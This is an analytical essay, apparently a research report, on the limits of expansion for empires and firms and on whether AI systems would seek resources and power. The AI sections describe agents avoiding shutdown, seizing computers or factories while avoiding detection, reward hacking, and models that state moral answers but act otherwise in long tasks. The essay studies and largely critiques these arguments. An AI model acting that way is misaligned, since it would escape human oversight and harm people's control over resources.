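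Suppose a state spends 10% of its income on protection, and this cost grows by 3% a year while income grows by 2%. Even if the state takes no new territory, the share reaches 20% after about 71 years and 40% after about 142. Halting expansion earlier, when protection took 5% of income, would delay these levels by about 71 years but not prevent them.

Some empires taxed their people much more heavily as they aged. Gilpin quotes the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who found that revenue from two Spanish taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596, while prices rose a little more than threefold. In the later Roman Empire, taxes were so high that some farmers abandoned their land. Such damage at home could make the circular territory of the previous section unprofitable at any size.

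Gilpin describes his ideas as generalisations from history, not hypotheses he has tested. They would also be hard to test as stated, because he counts a government as rational if it weighs costs against benefits, even if ignorance then leads it to fail. Napoleon's march to Moscow would therefore fit the theory as well as a conquest that stopped in time.

Gilpin reports two facts that fit poorly with his theory. States of very different sizes exist in the same period, which makes it doubtful that each period has a best size. States have also spent a smaller share of national income on protection in modern times than they used to, though his account of decline depends on that share rising. He attributes the smaller share to more effective weapons and to the security that Britain, and later the United States, provided for other countries.

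### Imperial overstretch

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that a great power needs wealth to pay for its armed forces, and armed forces to protect its wealth. As it grows, it acquires colonies, bases and allies that it promises to defend. Later, other countries industrialise and its share of world output falls, but the promises remain. Keeping them takes a larger part of its resources and leaves less for investment, so it falls further behind. Kennedy called this condition imperial overstretch.

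The idea was not new. An LSE (2023) retrospective finds it implicit in Thucydides' explanation of the fall of Athens, and quotes Kennedy as saying he "felt no great ownership" of it. The book became famous largely because Kennedy applied the idea to the United States. Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) quotes his claim that American interests and obligations were "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously". In *The Power Game* (2008), Kennedy recalls having to go to Washington to debate his thesis before the Senate.

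The link between military spending and economic decline is the weakest part of the argument. According to War on the Rocks (2015), the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye replied that defence spending is not necessarily an unproductive drain. Even where it is a drain, the effect may be slow. Suppose a country moves 3% of its output from its armed forces into investment, and its growth rises from 2% to 2.3% a year. After fifty years its economy will be about 16% larger than it would have been. If the government spends the money on pensions instead, growth may not rise at all.

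Huntington and Nye also pointed out that people had long predicted decline and had usually been wrong. Zelikow (2019) notes in *Decline or Renewal?* that Huntington counted five waves of such predictions about the United States since the 1950s. These failures are a good reason to doubt a confident forecast, but they don't show that Kennedy's mechanism is wrong, because the earlier forecasters may have had different reasons for their predictions.

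Kennedy's forecast was also more cautious than many readers thought. When he restated it in *The New York Review of Books* in 1990, he wrote that the United States was in relative decline compared with 1945 and risked overstretch if some worrying trends continued, but that the Soviet Union was in a much worse position. Nye replied in a letter to the magazine that the American numbers did not fit the theory. He had argued in his book *Bound to Lead* that 1945 was a misleading starting point, because the war had left America's competitors in ruins.

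The Soviet Union broke up the following year. The American economy grew strongly in the 1990s, while Japan, which many people had expected to overtake it, stagnated. Kennedy's last chapter therefore did badly as a prediction of American decline for at least a decade. But the United States cut defence spending from about 6% of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3% by 2000, so one of the trends he had warned about did not continue. It could do this mainly because its chief rival had collapsed.

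The American case therefore neither confirms nor refutes Kennedy's argument. The Soviet case fits it better, since the Soviet Union had a weak economy supporting an enormous army and a ring of dependent states. However, central planning would have caused serious problems even with a much smaller army.

### Whether conquest pays

Gilpin and Kennedy both expect foreign commitments to become a burden eventually. Some writers go further and say that conquering an industrial country never pays, because a modern nation will resist and the occupier will spend more on keeping order than it can extract. Liberman disagrees in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, Japan's empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial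 society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

Liberman thinks economic development makes a country easier to exploit, because it gives the occupier more ways to coerce people and gives people more reason to cooperate. A factory worker who depends on wages and buys food from a shop is easier to threaten than a farmer who grows his own.

Occupied France shows how much an invader could take. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day, or about 146 billion a year, for its own occupation. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarises research by the economist Filippo Occhino and his colleagues, the payments in 1943 were equivalent to 55.5% of French output. Until the Allies threatened to invade that year, Germany administered the country with fewer than 40,000 officers, who were unfit or too old for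 other service, while Marshal Pétain's government kept the population passive. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* puts the cost to the French at 16% of their consumption for twenty years.

These figures show what France paid, which is more than Germany gained. Germany's profit would exclude what it spent on invading France, stationing troops there, and defending the French coast. Even so, the payments were so large that the cost of suppressing resistance and administering the country can't have used up most of them.

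Liberman estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered economy is worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally of the same size. By this estimate, a state that conquers an economy of 60 units gains 30. But if the conquest frightens a neutral country with an economy of 50 units into joining the other side, the conqueror's enemies gain more than the conqueror does. An occupation can therefore be profitable and still leave the occupier weaker relative to its enemies.

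In *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev found Liberman's self-assurance disquieting and asked whether conquest was profitable in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. These examples are a reason not to apply Liberman's result to every conquest, but they are weaker evidence against his claim, which concerns industrial societies. Liberman accepts that conquest is often unprofitable where there is little industry.

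Liberman also accepts that conquest is not profitable when the occupier leaves too soon, puts strategy before profit, or lacks the will to be ruthless. The last exception is a problem, because a historian's only evidence that an occupier lacked will may be that he made little money. Liberman's cases are also fairly old, and a modern factory that depends on foreign parts, software and customers might be worth very little to an invader once the war cut it off from them.

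### Great powers in decline

A government that can no longer afford its commitments may give some of them up before it loses them. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) looked for such retrenchment in eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of economic output and stayed lower for at least five years. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the Belfer Center's summary of the study, reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the cases. The faster a power declined, the more it cut back. War broke out close to the change in rank in only one to four cases.

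The summary compares what declining and other great powers did over five years.

| Measure | Declining powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | Fell 0.8% | Rose 2.1% (powers not in decline) |
| Military spending | Rose 2.2% | Rose 8.4% (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

The average declining power kept increasing its military spending, but more slowly. Much of what MacDonald and Parent call retrenchment was therefore restraint rather than the kind of withdrawal an overextended army has to make.

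Six of the fifteen powers that retrenched recovered their former rank, and none of the three that did not retrench recovered theirs. This is weak evidence for retrenchment because the comparison group is so small. If retrenchment made no difference and chance decided which six of the eighteen recovered, all three would still have failed to recover about 27% of the time.

MacDonald and Parent later expanded the argument into a book with sixteen cases. According to Defense One (2018), they again found that most states responded to decline promptly and in proportion. Zelikow agrees with their main conclusion but criticises their use of economic output to measure decline. By this measure, the United States never declined after 1870, even in the 1970s, when Americans worried a great deal about decline. China did not decline either, despite the famine of 1958–62 and the Cultural Revolution. A critic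 in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012) had already objected to the measure. Zelikow thinks a list of declines based on what people believed at the time might be three times as long but would still contain many successful retrenchments.

He also thinks recovery can be more dangerous than decline, and gives Russia as an example. After its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, Russia reduced its ambitions in East Asia and settled an old rivalry with Britain. Its economy became the fourth largest in the world, and in 1912 Russia began a large expansion of its armed forces. Russian leaders felt they had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another, and now thought they could be tougher. The recovery also frightened Germany. In the crisis of July 1914, both reactions helped bring about a war that destroyed the Russian monarchy.

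None of this shows whether expansion causes decline, because a power can fall in the ranking when a neighbour grows faster, even if it has never overextended itself. But the study is evidence against the idea that great powers usually keep all their commitments until they are bankrupt.

### Why one firm doesn't do everything

A firm that has grown too large can often sell a division, but a government can rarely sell a province. Firms are therefore useful for studying limits on size that do not depend on an enemy.

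In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why a single big firm does not carry out all production. He argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer can replace many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

But organising work inside a firm also has costs, and Coase expected them to rise as the firm grew. The person in charge has more to organise and makes more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Some people may also want higher pay to work for a large firm than for a small one. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

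Suppose every market transaction costs 10. Inside the firm, the first transaction costs 4.5 to organise, the second 5, and so on, rising by 0.5 each time. The twelfth costs 10, so the firm has no reason to add a thirteenth. At that size it saves 33 compared with buying everything. If it continued to 23 transactions, it would save nothing.

A new technology can move this limit in either direction. Coase says that the telephone will tend to enlarge firms because managers can direct work from further away, but he adds in a footnote that it may also make market dealings cheaper. If the telephone cuts the cost of organising each transaction in the example by 2 and the cost of using the market by 1, the firm grows from 12 transactions to 14. If the savings are reversed, it shrinks to 10.

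Economists have studied this limit more in theory than in practice. In *Limits of Firm Size*, Canback found no systematic study of the disadvantages of size. He quotes the economist George Stigler, who reasoned that if size were a great advantage, smaller companies would soon disappear. Their survival suggests that in most industries the advantages of size run out beyond a certain size. It doesn't show that firms above that size do badly, since large and small firms might be equally efficient.

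### Control loss

In 1967 Oliver Williamson, also an economist, offered a more specific reason why large firms become harder to run. He called it control loss, meaning that an organisation carries out its leaders' aims less faithfully as it adds levels. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces much of his argument, which draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn a picture of an owl, each copying the previous version, it had become a recognisable cat. Williamson thought that instructions going down through a firm, and reports coming back up, are distorted in a similar way.

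If each hand-over preserves a fraction α of what the person above intended, and the firm has n levels, the fraction that reaches the bottom is:

αⁿ⁻¹

In a firm with six levels, instructions pass through five hand-overs from top to bottom. If 90% of the intent survives each hand-over (α = 0.9), about 59% of the original intent (0.9⁵) reaches the bottom level.

The next table uses invented figures to show how this could limit a firm's size. Each manager directs ten people. Each worker costs 100 and would produce 150 if the leader's intentions reached the workers in full, but output falls in proportion to the share of those intentions that is lost. The figures leave out managers' pay.

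| Hand-overs | Workers | Intent that arrives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 350 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 2,150 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 9,350 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | −15,850 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | About −1.1 million |

The best size for this firm is 1,000 workers, but it would be ten million if each hand-over preserved 95% instead of 90%. So Williamson's argument can't predict how big a firm will grow without a fairly precise measurement of α. Perfect transmission would remove this limit, which is one reason to ask whether copies of an AI system would be subject to it.

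A leader can also reduce levels by giving each manager more people to direct. Reaching 100 workers takes two hand-overs if each manager directs ten people and three if each directs five. Smaller teams may get clearer instructions from their manager, though, so the firm with more levels does not always lose more.

Other economists have denied that control loss must limit size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it need not if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Marris and Mueller built a model in 1980 in which a firm can grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both conclusions. They object to Marris and Mueller's model because it allows a copied message to be more faithful than the original, which no amount of monitoring could achieve.

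Losses multiply as Williamson assumed when a message passes along a single chain, but the head of a firm has other sources of information. The head can visit a factory, count the finished goods, or ask customers whether they are satisfied, and can correct any mistake this reveals without waiting for a report to pass through every level. Losses need not multiply then, although a busy leader has limited time for such checks.

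Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. Using a computer simulation, they argue that every organisation will eventually become uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment. By this they mean its leaders will know too little to work out what has gone wrong. The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to test, because a firm still under control after a century could lose control later.

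### Growing too fast

Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that management limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. New managers have to learn the business and get used to working with the people already there, and a firm can't hire that shared experience from outside. Once the new managers have it, they can help train the next group.

Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers and needs 80 of them to run its existing business. If each of the other 20 can train one newcomer a year, the firm can add 20 managers and grow by about 20%. The next year it has 120 managers, needs 96 for the existing business, and can train 24 more. If it continues to grow at 20% a year, it can double in size about every four years. But if it hires 50 newcomers in the first year, training them will occupy 50 experienced managers and leave only 50 to do the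 work of 80.

A similar problem held up the German railways in 1941, when engineers converted the track faster than other units could equip the depots. A firm that grows too fast can usually recover by waiting for its new managers to gain experience. Recovery is harder if its customers leave or its debts come due in the meantime.

Buying another company doesn't avoid the problem, because its managers know their own business but not the buyer's, and someone still has to make the two work together. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, examined how investors reacted to American acquisitions between 1980 and 2001 by measuring the change in the buyer's market value over the three days around each announcement. They counted only deals worth at least 1% of the buyer's assets.

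From 1998 to 2001, shareholders of acquiring companies lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with 1.6 cents per dollar in the 1980s. The sellers' gains did not make up for these losses. In purchases of publicly traded companies, the combined value of buyers and sellers fell by $134 billion.

Yet the average deal in those years raised the buyer's share price by 0.69% relative to the market. The losses came from the 87 acquisitions, out of 4,136, that each cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion.

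| Acquisitions, 1998–2001 | Number | Total change in buyers' value | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses over $1 billion | 87 | −$397 billion | About −$4.6 billion |
| All others | 4,049 | +$157 billion | About +$39 million |

These 87 deals made up 2% of the acquisitions but 43% of the money spent. On average, their buyers lost $2.31 in market value for every dollar they paid. A company that pays $1 billion for something worthless loses only $1 billion, so investors must also have lowered their opinion of the buyer. Moeller and colleagues note that investors had valued these buyers very highly and had welcomed their previous acquisitions. This fits the economist Michael Jensen's suggestion that a high share price lets managers keep buying after they have run out of good targets. The buyers also did poorly after the deals.

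A three-day change in share price is an uncertain guide to what a deal was worth in 1998–2001, because the period included the end of a stock market boom, when investors were misjudging many companies. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* reports that over about twenty years, shareholders lost 5.9 cents for every dollar their companies spent on publicly traded firms, but gained overall when the companies bought subsidiaries. Managers may therefore have overpaid for well-known companies, which is a different mistake from growing faster than they could manage.

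### Size, speed and rivals

An organisation that reaches one of these limits may be able to stop safely, or it may go on losing ground, depending on what causes the limit.

| Limit | Mainly concerns | Whether stopping helps |
|---|---|---|
| Coase's organising costs | Size | Yes, and the firm can sell what it should not have added |
| Williamson's control loss | Size, through the number of levels | Yes, and removing levels can restore control |
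| Penrose's shortage of experienced managers | Speed | Yes, and growth can resume later |
| Gilpin's rising upkeep | Size at first, then time and rivals | Only for a while |
| Kennedy's overstretch | Rivals' growth compared with commitments | Only if the state also reduces its commitments |

The limits on size and speed mostly explain why growth stops or pauses. They lead to a reversal if leaders notice them too late or can't afford to retreat, as could happen in the circular territory. Rivals, by contrast, can take back what a state holds even when holding it is profitable.

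No one has measured how often these limits lead to a reversal. About 2% of the acquisitions in 1998–2001 brought very large losses, but these were losses in share price, which can fall without the firm losing the business. Twelve of MacDonald and Parent's eighteen declining powers did not regain their rank, but a state can lose its economic rank and keep all its territory. Their sample also leaves out powers that expanded without declining, so it can't show how often expansion ends badly.

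In occupied France, Germany's rivals imposed the limit. In 1943 Germany was collecting the equivalent of more than half of French output, so it had no financial reason to leave. It lost the country the following year because Allied armies landed on the coast.

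## Whether an AI would have reason to keep acquiring resources

In 1943 Germany was fighting a war that could use up everything it took from France. Some computer scientists and philosophers think a capable AI system would also have a reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal. Their thesis, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and power. An agent here is any system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal, whether or not it is conscious or greedy.

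In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system that can foresee the consequences of its actions will choose the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals, and that some of these, such as acquiring resources, will be the same for almost any goal. His favourite example is a robot that only plays chess. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it could use more computing power to choose its moves and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to acquire these resources quickly, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

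Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals. He considers the effort involved when he discusses how far an AI would go in removing its own irrationalities, but he names no point at which more resources would stop being worth the effort. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a later version of the argument, is more careful. It says that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. The agent would then have no reason to acquire more once they stopped helping.

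In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thinks an AI with no society to impress could still have reason to acquire many resources. He grants that people often accumulate wealth for social reasons such as status, but he argues that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent valued, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Expansion would also take little effort once an agent had built one self-reproducing spacecraft, because the spacecraft could make the rest, so even resources of slight value might be worth collecting.

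Bostrom also argues that impatience would not eventually stop the expansion. An agent that discounts the future puts almost no value today on resources it will gain in a million years, but the resources it must spend to gain them also lie in the future and are discounted by the same factor. For example, if an agent discounts at 5% a year and a spacecraft takes 50 years to bring in resources, it must bring in about 11.5 times what was spent on it to be worth launching, whether it leaves now or in a million years. Discounting could therefore prevent expansion from starting, but it would not halt it partway as long as the wait stays the same. If the agent had to bring everything home, the wait would grow with distance, and at some distance expansion would no longer be worthwhile.

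Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is about a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, with no serious rivals. He says that agents that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may often find that getting more isn't worth the resources it would take. The same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

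### More options at no cost

Part of the argument can be proved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it in terms of policies, which are complete plans of action. Let Π₁ be the policies an agent can follow now, Π₂ the policies it could follow with more resources, and V(π) the value it can expect from policy π. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁, and the old policies keep their values and cost nothing extra, then:

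sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

Here "sup" means the highest value the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Every old policy is still available and is worth what it was before, so new options may be useless, but they cannot make the best attainable result worse.

The result depends on the agent's goal, situation and environment staying fixed, but in practice acquiring something usually changes at least one of them. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 60, and a new machine would allow one worth 70.

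| Effect of getting the machine | Assumption that fails | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 | 70 |
| A delay that costs every plan a fifth of its value | The old options are still available, since the agent can no longer start today | 48 | 56 |
| Upkeep of 15 | The old options keep their value | 45 | 55 |
| An alarmed rival halves whatever the agent achieves | The environment stays the same | 30 | 35 |

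In the last three cases the agent would have done better without the machine, although the new plan beats the old one once it has the machine. An agent that compared only the plans available after it got the machine would think it had chosen well. If it could scrap the machine without spending anything, it could escape the upkeep and go back to 60, but it could not recover lost time or calm its rival. A conqueror usually can't give up a province freely, and giving it up usually doesn't recover the lost time or calm rivals either.

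The proof also concerns the best result the agent could reach, which may not be the result it gets. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a trained system might use its additional options badly. Having more options can then leave it worse off.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, thinks that results of this kind are trivial. If gaining an ability has no drawbacks, then by definition it can't leave an agent worse off. He is right that the proof is easy, but it means that anyone who claims an AI would keep expanding has to show that the next acquisition would have only small drawbacks, as well as being useful.

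### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is less than 1. They defined the agent's power in state s as:

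Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to do well later across those reward functions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state offers every future that another does, possibly with the states relabelled, it gives at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. It also proves that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route.

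A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can let people shut it down for good, or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. A patient agent accepts shutdown only when shutdown gets the 3, which happens in two of the six. If the room had nine places, shutdown would be best in only one case in ten.

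Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems concern policies that are optimal in a model, and a trained system may not follow an optimal policy.

### Three claims about power

Instrumental convergence is often treated as one claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides it into three, each stronger than the one before:

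- Some things, such as resources, would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even if power would help AI systems achieve their goals, someone would still have to show that they would care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain it.

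One argument for the third claim starts from the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. Designers often reward a measure that differs from what they want. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that most of these failures involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the indifference the third claim requires. He expects language models, which show a good grasp of moral questions, to be much less prone to such failures. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

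That answer is weak evidence, because a model may describe the right action in a conversation but do something else during a long task when a harmful step would help. It is also possible to understand a rule without giving it enough weight, as dishonest lawyers do.

Thorstad's objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues are stronger. He argues that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that an agent could seek power, as they define it, to save whales. He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the small example, suppose Dreamland has eight states in which the agent counts sheep, and the room still has only A and B. The best of the ten states is in Dreamland in 80% of the possible assignments, so the same reasoning implies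 that most agents would go there.

If that would happen, designers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But it is much more plausible that it wouldn't, probably because an agent would value all eight kinds of sheep-counting about equally. In that case, counting assignments is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can predict little about an agent's behavior from the range of goals it might have had. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training should do the same for an AI. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the share of possible goals that lead to a behavior as the probability of that behavior. It leaves open what training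 will produce, and on that question Thorstad relies mostly on comparisons with people.

Thorstad therefore shows that these leading arguments do not establish the third claim. He does not show that the claim is false, and the danger may not depend on it. In the argument for catastrophe that Thorstad examines, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. That could be true even if a wide range of intelligent agents would not.

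### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis but finds that it often predicts less than people expect. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He then considers an agent that maximises expected value and whose values are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another.

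If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, this agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set contains the other.

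Tarsney also allows comparisons in which the outcomes are relabelled, but he proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what such agents will tend to do. For four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, giving the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

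| Agent | Expected value if it rules one out | Expected value if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent only needs to avoid one bad outcome, so it prefers the first position, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices, so a forecaster would have to know something about the agent's goals, which instrumental convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

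An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he describes could expect to do better than having such power, whatever it values. Power that is close to absolute is almost as attractive. But the agent still has to consider the drawbacks of trying and what it can expect if it does not try.

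Suppose a successful bid for power brings the best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.2 without a bid should try if its chance of success is above about 20%, but one that already expects 0.9 should try only if its chance is above about 90%. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use in predicting what AI agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

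He adds that people worried about catastrophe may not need precise predictions, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough to worry. His results do not give that probability, because they assume random goals, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An agent's goal affects how much it has reason to acquire. Some goals need only a fixed amount of resources, some always benefit from more but by less each time, and some benefit equally from every addition. The table compares invented agents of each kind, all starting with nothing. The first agent's initial ten units are worth 10 each, and any more are worth nothing to it. For the second, R units are worth 40 × ln(1 + R) in total. For the third, every unit is worth 3. Each agent stops when acquiring another unit would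 use up more value than the unit adds.

| Cost of each unit | Fixed amount | Diminishing returns | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 units | 9 units | None |
| 2 | 10 units | 19 units | Never stops |
| 0.5 | 10 units | 79 units | Never stops |
| 0.1 | 10 units | 399 units | Never stops |

When resources are expensive, the agent with the unlimited goal acquires the least. Each unit is worth 3 to it, so at a cost of 4 per unit it acquires nothing. Once the cost falls below 3, it has no reason to stop unless the cost rises as it expands. The agent with diminishing returns acquires more each time the cost falls, but would continue forever only if additional units were free.

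The kind of goal an agent has also determines whether its gains can outweigh an aversion to harming people. Suppose each agent counts a serious harm to people as a loss of 1,000. The agent with the fixed goal can never gain more than 100, so it would never cause the harm. The agent with the unlimited goal would cause it for 334 units, leaving aside what it takes to acquire them. The agent with diminishing returns would need about 72 billion units. Thorstad mentions such "rapid swamping", where an achievable amount of a goal outweighs the harm of human disempowerment, as one kind of misalignment serious enough to support the third claim.

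Designers might therefore hope to make AI systems safe by giving them modest goals. Bostrom argues that this may not be enough.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It could use more resources to check, recheck, and test its checking equipment. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but if testing had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would keep testing and acquiring the resources to do so.

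The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the condition that testing uses no resources. Suppose success is worth 1,000, there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each test finds and corrects nine-tenths of the mistakes that remain. The first test is worth 9, the second 0.9, the third 0.09, and so on. If each test uses resources worth 1, the agent should run one and stop. If each uses resources worth 0.001, it should run four. Even a very large reduction in the resources needed per test justifies only a few more tests, and the agent does not need the resources of another planet to run them.

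Bostrom makes a similar argument about an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to make better plans and build stronger defences, and he thinks this might continue indefinitely because acquiring more would keep getting easier. That requires the effort to fall at least as fast as the benefit. In the paperclip example, the benefit falls by nine-tenths with every test, and few things get easier that quickly for long. Extra defences might stay valuable for longer, though, because a single undetected enemy could destroy everything the agent cared about.

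Acquiring resources can also make the agent's success less certain. If taking over a factory to run the second test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will respond by destroying the paperclips, the agent loses about 1 on average and gains only 0.9. An agent that cares about certainty therefore has a reason to avoid alarming anyone, unless it is sure nobody can stop it, which is the case Bostrom mainly has in mind.

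A designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The agent would then have no need to run further tests. But a plan that involves seizing a factory might also have a 99% chance of success, and the instruction would not rule it out. The agent would also need a reason to prefer plans that use fewer resources. Tarsney raises the possibility that an agent is averse to seeking power, and so holds back even when power would serve its other goals. A strong enough aversion would outweigh the value of one more test.

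Small differences in how a designer words the goal could also matter. An agent whose goal is for 32 paperclips to exist at noon on Friday may gather more resources than it needs beforehand, but after noon it has no reason to keep checking or protecting the paperclips. If the goal is instead for the paperclips to last as long as possible, the task has no end point, and the agent could always use more resources to guard them.

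## Which limits on expansion would bind an AI

Even an AI that always had a use for more resources would need effort and resources to get and keep them. As armies, states and firms expand, they have to operate over longer distances, guard what they hold, delegate more, and cope with exhausted resources and the reactions of others. These difficulties take different forms for an AI, depending on whether it acquires computing power, money or territory.

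| Cost | Computing power | Money | Territory on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | High only for closely linked tasks | Almost none | Transport and slow repairs |
| Guarding | Providers can cut off access | Banks and courts can freeze accounts | Unwilling inhabitants need policing |
| Delegation | Copies may develop different aims | Managers may cheat | Local rulers may break away |
| Depletion | Chips wear out and electricity runs short | Large purchases push up prices | Mines and soil run out |
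| Reactions of others | Governments restrict access | Customers and partners leave | Neighbours form alliances |

### Distance and guarding

A data centre on another continent can be almost as useful to an AI as one next door. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip to a computer 5,000 km away takes about 50 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters if the computer works for an hour between messages, but a computer that needs a reply after every millisecond of work spends 98% of its time waiting. An AI can therefore spread separate tasks around the world but has to keep closely linked ones in one place.

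The delay matters more to a mind that thinks quickly. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers minds that run much faster than human ones. For a mind a million times as fast as a person, waiting a tenth of a second would be like waiting more than a day. Such a mind could hold a conversation in real time only with machines in the same building.

An AI needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs. As long as people provide these, they can stop the AI by withholding them, without having to defeat it, just as an enemy could starve an army by closing its only road.

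How much guarding an AI must do depends largely on whether it acquires its resources lawfully. A company that buys a data centre leaves most of the guarding to the police and the courts. An AI that took over other people's computers would have no such protection, and the danger of discovery would grow with every machine, much as Clausewitz's attacker becomes more exposed as his thinly guarded road lengthens. Suppose each machine has a 0.1% chance of being noticed in a given month, and one discovery leads investigators to all the others. With 100 machines, the chance of losing everything that month is about 10%. With 1,000, it is about 63%.

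Computing power can also become more productive as an AI gets more of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a developer that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a more efficient one. Output would then more than double, and so would income if prices stayed the same. But prices usually fall when supply rises. If output grew to 2.3 times its old level and prices fell by 40%, income would rise by only 38%, even though the developer would be paying for twice as much computing power.

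### What power costs

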